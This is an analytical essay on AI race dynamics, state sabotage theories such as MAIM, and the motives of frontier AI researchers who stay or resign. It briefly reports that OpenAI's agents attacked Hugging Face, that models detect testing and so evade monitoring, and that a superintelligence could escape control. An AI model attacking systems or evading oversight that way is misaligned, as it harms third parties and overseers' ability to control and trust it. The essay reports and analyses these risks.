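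Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. In June, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence laboratory. It also tried to recruit researchers from its competitors, with signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to OpenAI's Sam Altman. A similar failure might have put a start-up out of business, but Meta responded by spending more because its advertising business could pay for it.

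Three years after Google's code red, Altman declared one at OpenAI. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the model beat OpenAI's on many tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was similar. In March it closed its video generator, Sora. Many observers saw this as a move towards coding and business products, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2026). Anthropic was growing fast in both areas. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, OpenAI told investors that its head start in acquiring computers gave it a key advantage (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026)). Altman had by then cut his forecast of infrastructure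 spending from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion by 2030, so OpenAI was economising on some things to keep competing, rather than simply spending more whenever a rival did well.

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' hostility toward each other. But these companies had lost customers, prestige or a place on a leaderboard, not a race to AGI, and they could hope to recover within months. They might respond differently to a rival whose AI was rapidly improving itself.

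### How long a lead lasts

Recent leads have been too short to make a well-funded follower lose hope of catching up. In late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models within 24 days of one another, and each company could claim the best result on some important test.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. In January 2026 it reported that every model to set a new high on this index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had matched those scores an average of seven months later, with gaps of four to 14 months. A few months earlier, Epoch had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months. That figure is smaller partly because some open models were American.

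An average lag in test scores may understate a leader's advantage, because companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while and developers can tune a model to do well on known tests. Followers can also download an open model and build on it instead of paying to develop their own. This makes it easier for them both to stay in the AI business and to stop competing at the frontier.

### Companies that left the frontier

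Several companies stopped trying to build the most capable models, mainly because they could not afford to continue. Inflection, an American start-up led by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 but struggled to make money from its chatbot. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his roughly 70 employees, and paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses. Suleyman set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in 2025.

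Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, made a similar deal with Google in August 2024. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion and rehired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google three years earlier. It also hired about 30 of Character.AI's 130 staff and made Shazeer one of the technical leaders of Gemini. Character.AI stopped training large models from scratch because, its interim chief executive told the Financial Times, this had become too expensive even for a very well-funded start-up. It built on other developers' open models instead.

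Aleph Alpha had been Germany's main hope for an independent competitor to OpenAI. In 2024 it moved from building large language models to helping companies and public bodies use AI, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that a European language model was not enough of a business by itself.

The Chinese company 01.AI stopped training very large models around the beginning of 2025. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that only the biggest technology companies could afford to train them. Part of its training team moved to Alibaba, and 01.AI began helping businesses use DeepSeek's models.

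These firms behaved much like followers in economic models of patent races. They were behind, continuing was getting more expensive, and they had little hope of overtaking the leaders. They could also get much of the benefit of better AI without building it. But none of them left because the work was dangerous or because a rival had reached AGI, and some of the best researchers at three of the four went to larger developers. Google and Microsoft gained experienced staff when Character.AI and Inflection withdrew, so the race lost little talent.

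### Sabotage instead of surrender

A state that falls behind can sabotage its rival's project, an option Inflection did not have. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta three months later, expect a state to do this if it sees a rival approaching superintelligence.

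Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would find a rival's superintelligence project intolerable whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival kept control, it could dominate every other state, and if it lost control, everyone might die. A threatened state would therefore start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If these failed, it could attack the power stations and cooling systems that data centres need, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Each state would expect this and hold back from a bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

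*Superintelligence Strategy* criticises proposals for an American Manhattan Project to build AGI, which a commission advising Congress on China had recommended in November 2024, because China would notice such a project and could attack it. To make deterrence through such threats more stable, the paper recommends that states spell out what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and let each other inspect AI projects.

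Whether a threat of sabotage is credible depends on how much sabotage would achieve. Suppose a government puts the harm from a hostile state's victory at 2,000 units and the chance of that victory at 60 per cent. Sabotage that halved this chance would prevent 600 units of expected harm, so the government would attack unless it expected retaliation to do more harm than that. If sabotage delayed the project and lowered the chance to 55 per cent, it would prevent only 100 units, and even a modest threat of retaliation would deter the government.

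The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison soon after "Superintelligence Strategy" proposed it. Mutual assured destruction works because each side can retaliate after an attack. MAIM requires a state to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. A developer can also restore a spoiled training run from a saved copy, or spread its work over many data centres.

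States may also not know when to act. A better training method is harder to spot than a missile launch because it can look like routine laboratory work. A state might wait too long for proof, or act on suspicion and start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that AI companies are poorly protected against spies and that deterrence does not require certainty. A leader may slow down if it faces a fair chance that its rivals will find out and attack.

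If they are right, the AI project with the largest lead would also be the most likely target of an attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman draw a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). A government would race for superintelligence because it believed that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes this should also believe that racing would defeat its own purpose, for three reasons:

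- A rival facing permanent defeat might go to war to prevent it.
- A system powerful enough to defeat every other country might also escape its makers' control, and haste would make this more likely.
- If the government did win and keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overturn the democracy they meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, the situation shown in the first payoff table in the section on conditional stops. They therefore think the two governments could stop racing if each could verify that the other was holding back, without either changing its goals.

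A government could accept their logic and still race if it doubted that its rival would hold back. Two governments that distrust each other on trade, Taiwan and espionage may never be confident enough to hold back when they can't see each other's research.

The argument also assumes that governments take the risk of losing control seriously. Officials who thought their own engineers could control a superintelligence would see mostly advantages in winning, and would face a prisoner's dilemma instead. Others may not believe that winning would bring a decisive advantage. They might treat AI as an ordinary industry in which they want their own companies to outsell foreign ones, and *The Manhattan Trap* gives them little reason to stop.

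### What Washington and Beijing have done in 2026

The American government's behaviour fits this last description at least as well as it fits a race for superintelligence. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government convinced that the first AGI would decide the world's future would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the means to build one. Supporters of the sales argued that blocking them would lead China to develop better chips of its own sooner.

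The administration has also been willing to handicap a leading US developer. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation previously reserved for firms suspected of working with foreign adversaries, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). OpenAI announced the same evening that it would take over Anthropic's role, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026).

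After the summer's security incidents, Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence (The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026)). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, according to the Associated Press, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. In October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

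China is behind on most measures, but its government has shown no sign of conceding. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, and emphasizes wide use over reaching AGI first. A country with that goal can gain a great deal from models seven months behind the best, so it has less reason than an American developer either to panic about second place or to stop.

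The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to limit its own developers. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

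The incident channel could still be useful if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about sabotage. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a similar group of agents had broken into Chinese data centres, the Chinese government might reasonably have suspected the American government, and nobody in Washington could have explained the attack during that week.

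## Why capabilities researchers stay and what has made some leave

Companies and governments can't build AGI without capabilities researchers, and a researcher can resign without anyone's permission. Few resign, although some think AI might kill everyone. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of their motives, so the best evidence comes from interviews and from what researchers said when they left.

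The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier companies for about an hour each, off the record. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, some thought it was coming whatever they did, and some wanted to secure their own future. These are one journalist's impressions, but former employees describe their colleagues similarly.

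### Pay and unvested shares

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That October, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of their shares at a $500 billion valuation. Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by 2026 some applicants to AI companies were paying thousands of dollars for coaching and practice interviews. The head of one coaching company said the expense made sense if it raised a person's salary by $200,000.

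Much of this pay comes as shares that vest, or become the employee's to keep, over several years. A researcher who receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $3 million by leaving after one year, or $9 million if the company has tripled in value by then. So leaving becomes more expensive as the company succeeds, which may also be when its systems are becoming most dangerous. Vested shares can make leaving easier, because a rich researcher can afford to stop working.

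Some people want the money for protection. Sun describes a fear of joining a "permanent underclass" of people who own nothing valuable when AI takes over most work and cannot earn a living afterwards.

Anthropic tries to find out how much applicants care about money. One told Axios that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Another applicant wrote on an anonymous website that they had said they would be unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Applicants can easily guess what Anthropic wants to hear, so the question probably reveals little. Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to Axios' source.

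If a rival's AGI made every other AI company worthless, unvested shares would no longer give researchers at those companies a reason to stay. But the shares would still be valuable if a second AGI was. Human intelligence amplification (HIA) would not reduce researchers' pay unless investors lost interest in AI. A stock-market crash or a law against frontier training would weaken this financial motive much sooner.

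A donor could also pay researchers to stop. Paying a thousand researchers $5 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which a few of the richest people could afford for a while. But the companies could hire replacements, and the offer would attract new people to the field hoping to collect the money.

### Status and curiosity

A researcher who leaves also gives up colleagues and a place in a small, admired profession. Sun says "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, applied to pessimists who would supposedly have blocked the Industrial Revolution. Start-ups such as Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labour, have much more prestige. She worries most about young people, who may avoid safety work because caution looks timid. Technical safety research seems to have lost less status, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have publicly warned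 about AI.

The stigma of wanting a slowdown may be fading inside the companies, now that so many employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier* and a researcher no longer has to speak up alone. If a rival built AGI first, researchers would lose the chance at that glory, as the Soviets did when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, but researchers could still enjoy working in a brilliant team. Amplified people might change whose approval researchers want, as Benson-Tilsen assumes in the argument about morale.

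Curiosity is a harder motive to remove. In 2015 Bostrom asked Hinton why he did AI research when he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to the New Yorker. Rotblat heard much the same from his colleagues at Los Alamos.

Benson-Tilsen suspects that a lack of peers pushes some gifted children towards AI, and thinks that if they were around many children like themselves, they might prefer "doing science together rather than trying to build a scientist".

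A rival's AGI would disappoint researchers who wanted to make the discovery themselves, but if the rival kept its methods secret, others would still want to know how it worked. HIA would offer new puzzles in biology, which may not interest someone who is fascinated by artificial minds. Automation might do more to weaken curiosity as a reason to stay, because if AI systems come to do most of the research, researchers could spend their time approving experiments they didn't think of.

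### Cures and abundance

Sun found that some researchers' optimism about AI was genuine. But when she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all had no idea, and many expected AI to take a lot of jobs within a few years. They seem to expect the benefits they are working towards to come after a painful period for other people.

Somebody else's AGI could satisfy this motive better than it could satisfy any other. A researcher who wants a cure for cancer should be glad if a rival's AGI finds one, provided that the AGI is safe and its owner shares the results. HIA could also satisfy this motive, but probably decades later.

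A researcher's choice of job gives some indication of how much they are motivated by curing disease. AI systems built for a single purpose already help biologists. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Someone who cared only about cures could work on systems like that at much less risk to the world. A researcher who prefers to work on general systems either expects them to find cures much sooner or has other reasons as well.

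### The belief that one's own company is safer

Some researchers stay because they think AI is dangerous and don't trust others to develop it responsibly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote that people there understood the stakes but believed no one else would act responsibly, so "they must do it themselves" (quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*). According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, says senior staff at the leading companies see themselves as the good side and think stopping would make matters worse.

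Coxon and Kokotajlo both criticize their former employers, but people who have stayed give similar reasons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Staying at a careful company can reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it. Suppose a careless winner would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful winner 15 per cent. If the careful company's staff raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, they reduce the total risk by half a point. But if their work also makes every other developer hurry, and this adds one point to the risk, they increase the total by half a point.

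*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety researchers inside AI companies can do harm too. Their methods for inspecting and aligning models help turn those models into useful products, and their findings about dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones. Managers can also assign them work they didn't sign up for and fire them if they refuse.

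This motive would disappear if a careful rival won, and grow stronger if a careless one made progress. HIA would have little effect on it. Researchers might also change their minds if their own company broke its promises, or if outside evaluators found that its rivals were just as careful. Coxon says he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make it cut corners.

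### Fear of a rival state and hope for a successor

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. Researchers who mainly fear China should be relieved if another American company reaches AGI first. If China got there first, they might work harder, as Soviet scientists did after Hiroshima, for as long as they thought they could catch up. HIA would reassure them only if it came before a rival's AGI. An agreement that both governments could verify would reduce their fear much more.

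A few people in AI would be happy for machines to replace humans, or wouldn't mind. At a conference workshop, one told Sun that everyone there was worried about what AGI would do to humans, but he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. Another influential figure said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

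Sun doesn't think such views are common at AI companies, but so few people can build frontier AI that even unusual beliefs among them may matter. A rival's AGI would give people with these views what they want, since they presumably care little about which company builds it. HIA would not satisfy them, because amplified people would still be human.

### What researchers say about risk and speed

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before most of the advances and incidents that now worry people. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and about 10 per cent of the recipients replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói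 félnek* (2026).

For one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (the 2023 wording, as reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, and the average rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. In 2024, AI Impacts combined three versions of the question and found that 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

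The exact wording of the question seems to matter little. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four ways, and according to a *FAQ* about its methods, the median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. Estimates can vary much more with who is asked, and before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was between 40 and 60 per cent.

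AI Impacts also asked researchers what global pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 9 per cent in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey, in which 15.6 per cent chose "much faster", according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*.

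Respondents to the 2023 survey were told to assume that any change of pace would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown would not let rivals overtake them. Even so, only about a third wanted a slowdown. This suggests that many AI researchers would not stop even if their rivals did, because they like the current pace or want a faster one.

Opinion may have shifted since then. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and almost 40 per cent wanted frontier development to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping, apparently in the same survey.

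Most of the people in these surveys don't work at frontier companies. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents those who do, because their employers now publish less. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, has invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey and promised a report, but it doesn't appear to have published one. It had earlier surveyed staff about the barriers to whistleblowing, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

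The nonprofit Palisade Research has filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of them when SMARTmania covered the project. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says the group isn't representative because too many of them work on safety. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her as well, because an AI company pays her.

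A researcher can think the risk is high and still stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He also says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Staying is consistent with these views if he thinks the danger would be greater without him.

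Researchers' silence about a ban on AGI can be just as hard to interpret, because a researcher who doesn't call for a ban may still wish for one. In the discussion of *safety researchers should take public stance*, one commenter said that a ban might be nice in theory but had no realistic political chance, and preferred to save any public advocacy for policies that governments might adopt.

### People who left the work

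Joseph Redmon is one of the clearest examples of a capabilities researcher who quit. He created YOLO, a fast system for recognising objects in images. In February 2020 he said on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because, although he had loved the work, he could no longer ignore its military uses and its threat to privacy.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He thought Google had behaved responsibly, but he had come to expect machines to become cleverer than people much sooner than he once thought. He was also near the end of his career, so he had less to lose than a young researcher.

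Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. To keep their vested shares, departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. In May, after Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anybody's vested shares, and he kept his.

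Others have left for related reasons. Rosie Campbell, who also left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had become more closed and that it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. Steven Adler, a safety researcher there, announced in January 2025 that he had left. The pace of development frightened him, and he thought that even a responsible developer would face rivals that cut corners. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril" and saying he hoped to study poetry. Jeffrey Ladish says he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight.

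Unlike most of these people, Coxon worked directly on making models more capable. He is a 27-year-old mathematician who spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that the models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they could now detect when someone was testing them. This and the pressure to win finally made him quit.

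At first he meant only to leave, because he felt he couldn't "be part of this anymore", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he then publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, in posts that 100 million people saw. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

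These people left because of what AI might do, or because they no longer trusted their employer. None of them said they had left because a rival was ahead or because something else could replace AGI. Most of those who left OpenAI and Anthropic had worked on safety, security or policy. If such people leave while capabilities researchers stay, a company may become less careful without slowing down.

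### People who left to compete

Some researchers have left one developer over safety and then joined or founded another. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after disagreements about its direction, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company promised to build nothing except a safe superintelligence, and investors soon gave it $1 billion. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work with Sutskever, resigned the same week Sutskever left. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic.

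These people may well have made AI development safer, but they stayed in the race, and two of the departures added a new developer to it. In the models of AI races described earlier, more competitors can mean more danger. If a developer discourages its cautious researchers, they may just go to work for its rivals.

### If I leave, someone else will do it

When Hinton left Google, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with a familiar excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." His career offers some support for this, since several people independently discovered backpropagation, the training method he helped make famous. But he kept working on neural networks for decades when few others believed in them, and without him the field might have taken longer to succeed.

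Redmon's departure is a better test. About two months after he announced it, other researchers released YOLOv4, which was more accurate than his last version, and more versions followed. He had published his methods, many people were already using them, and the next step was to improve them rather than to come up with a new idea. A researcher is harder to replace if few people have the necessary skill, if the work depends on a company's secrets, or if nobody else is close to the same idea. A company that offers one researcher $250 million presumably thinks that person would be hard to replace.

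Even a replaceable researcher can slow the work slightly by leaving. Suppose the company takes three months to fill the post, and the new person is 80 per cent as productive. The company loses all of the researcher's output for three months and a fifth of it for the next nine, which adds up to 40 per cent over the first year. If the new person comes from a competitor, the competitor slows down too. If they come from outside AI, the total number of researchers working towards AGI stays the same.

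Some researchers believe both that anyone could replace them and that their presence makes the company safer, but they can't be entirely right about both. If a replacement would do exactly the same work, staying doesn't make the company safer. A safety researcher might reply that a replacement would be less careful, but that would mean the researcher isn't fully replaceable.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar choice. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and work faster. Someone who judges only by results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. On this view, George can reasonably refuse even though his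 refusal won't prevent any weapons from being developed.

The excuse that someone else would do the work has a problem even for people who judge only by results. If ten people could fill a post, all ten can truthfully give that excuse, although nobody would do the work if they all refused. Irving similarly complains that the companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem. He thinks they could stop unilaterally.

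A resignation can also influence people unconnected to the vacant post. Anthropic could find someone else to work on pretraining, but that would not undo the effect of Coxon's warning. Amodei published his call for slower development four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon may have had little to do with it, since the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry, but he had drawn attention to the subject.

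If a rival built AGI, researchers elsewhere would feel surer that it had been coming anyway. They might feel less guilty about their own part, but they would also have less reason to think that anyone had needed them. As long as somebody still wanted to build AGI, HIA would leave researchers with the excuse that someone else would do it if they didn't. A global ban would weaken that excuse far more, because they could no longer assume this.

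### Leaving together

Resigning with a hundred other researchers might change a great deal even if resigning alone would change nothing. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of collective action, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model also applies to resignations.

Suppose each of 100 researchers has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must leave before they will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 leaves without waiting for anyone, the one with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have gone. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first researcher would still leave, but nobody would follow because everyone else would be waiting for at least two departures.

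A survey would find almost no difference between the two groups, even though the first loses everybody and the second loses only one person. It is therefore very hard to tell from opinion polls or a few resignations how close a company is to a mass departure. If one more person left the second group for any reason, such as illness, that would start the whole sequence of departures.

Real companies can interrupt the sequence by replacing the people who leave with others who are keener to stay, and by discouraging departing staff from explaining themselves, as OpenAI's agreements did. The cover story about Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had the same effect. Researchers could respond with a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it. Someone with a threshold of 50 could then sign immediately without risking being the only person to resign.

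OpenAI's staff made a similar joint threat in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman on a Friday. By Monday, most employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, and OpenAI announced within five days of his dismissal that Altman would return.

The letter shows how quickly staff can organise and how much power they have together. But Microsoft had promised them all jobs, so they could continue the same work. They also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Researchers who walked out over safety because they wanted to end the work would have to give up both the work and the money.

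In 1974 biologists paused some of their own research. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might spread disease or cause cancer. That July, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the pause, though many had disliked it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year.

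The biologists gave up much less than AI researchers would. They postponed some experiments for several months, kept their jobs and carried on with other research. Most of them also relied on public grants, and few companies were competing to sell the results.

AI researchers could borrow the idea of refusing particular experiments instead of resigning. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and urged them to call for different conditions. Each person would give up less by joining others in refusing to start such runs than by leaving. The researchers would also have to agree on when it was safe to begin. The biologists at Asilomar could do this because they knew ways to contain bacteria, including the use of weakened strains that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, but nobody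 yet knows how to contain or align a superintelligence.
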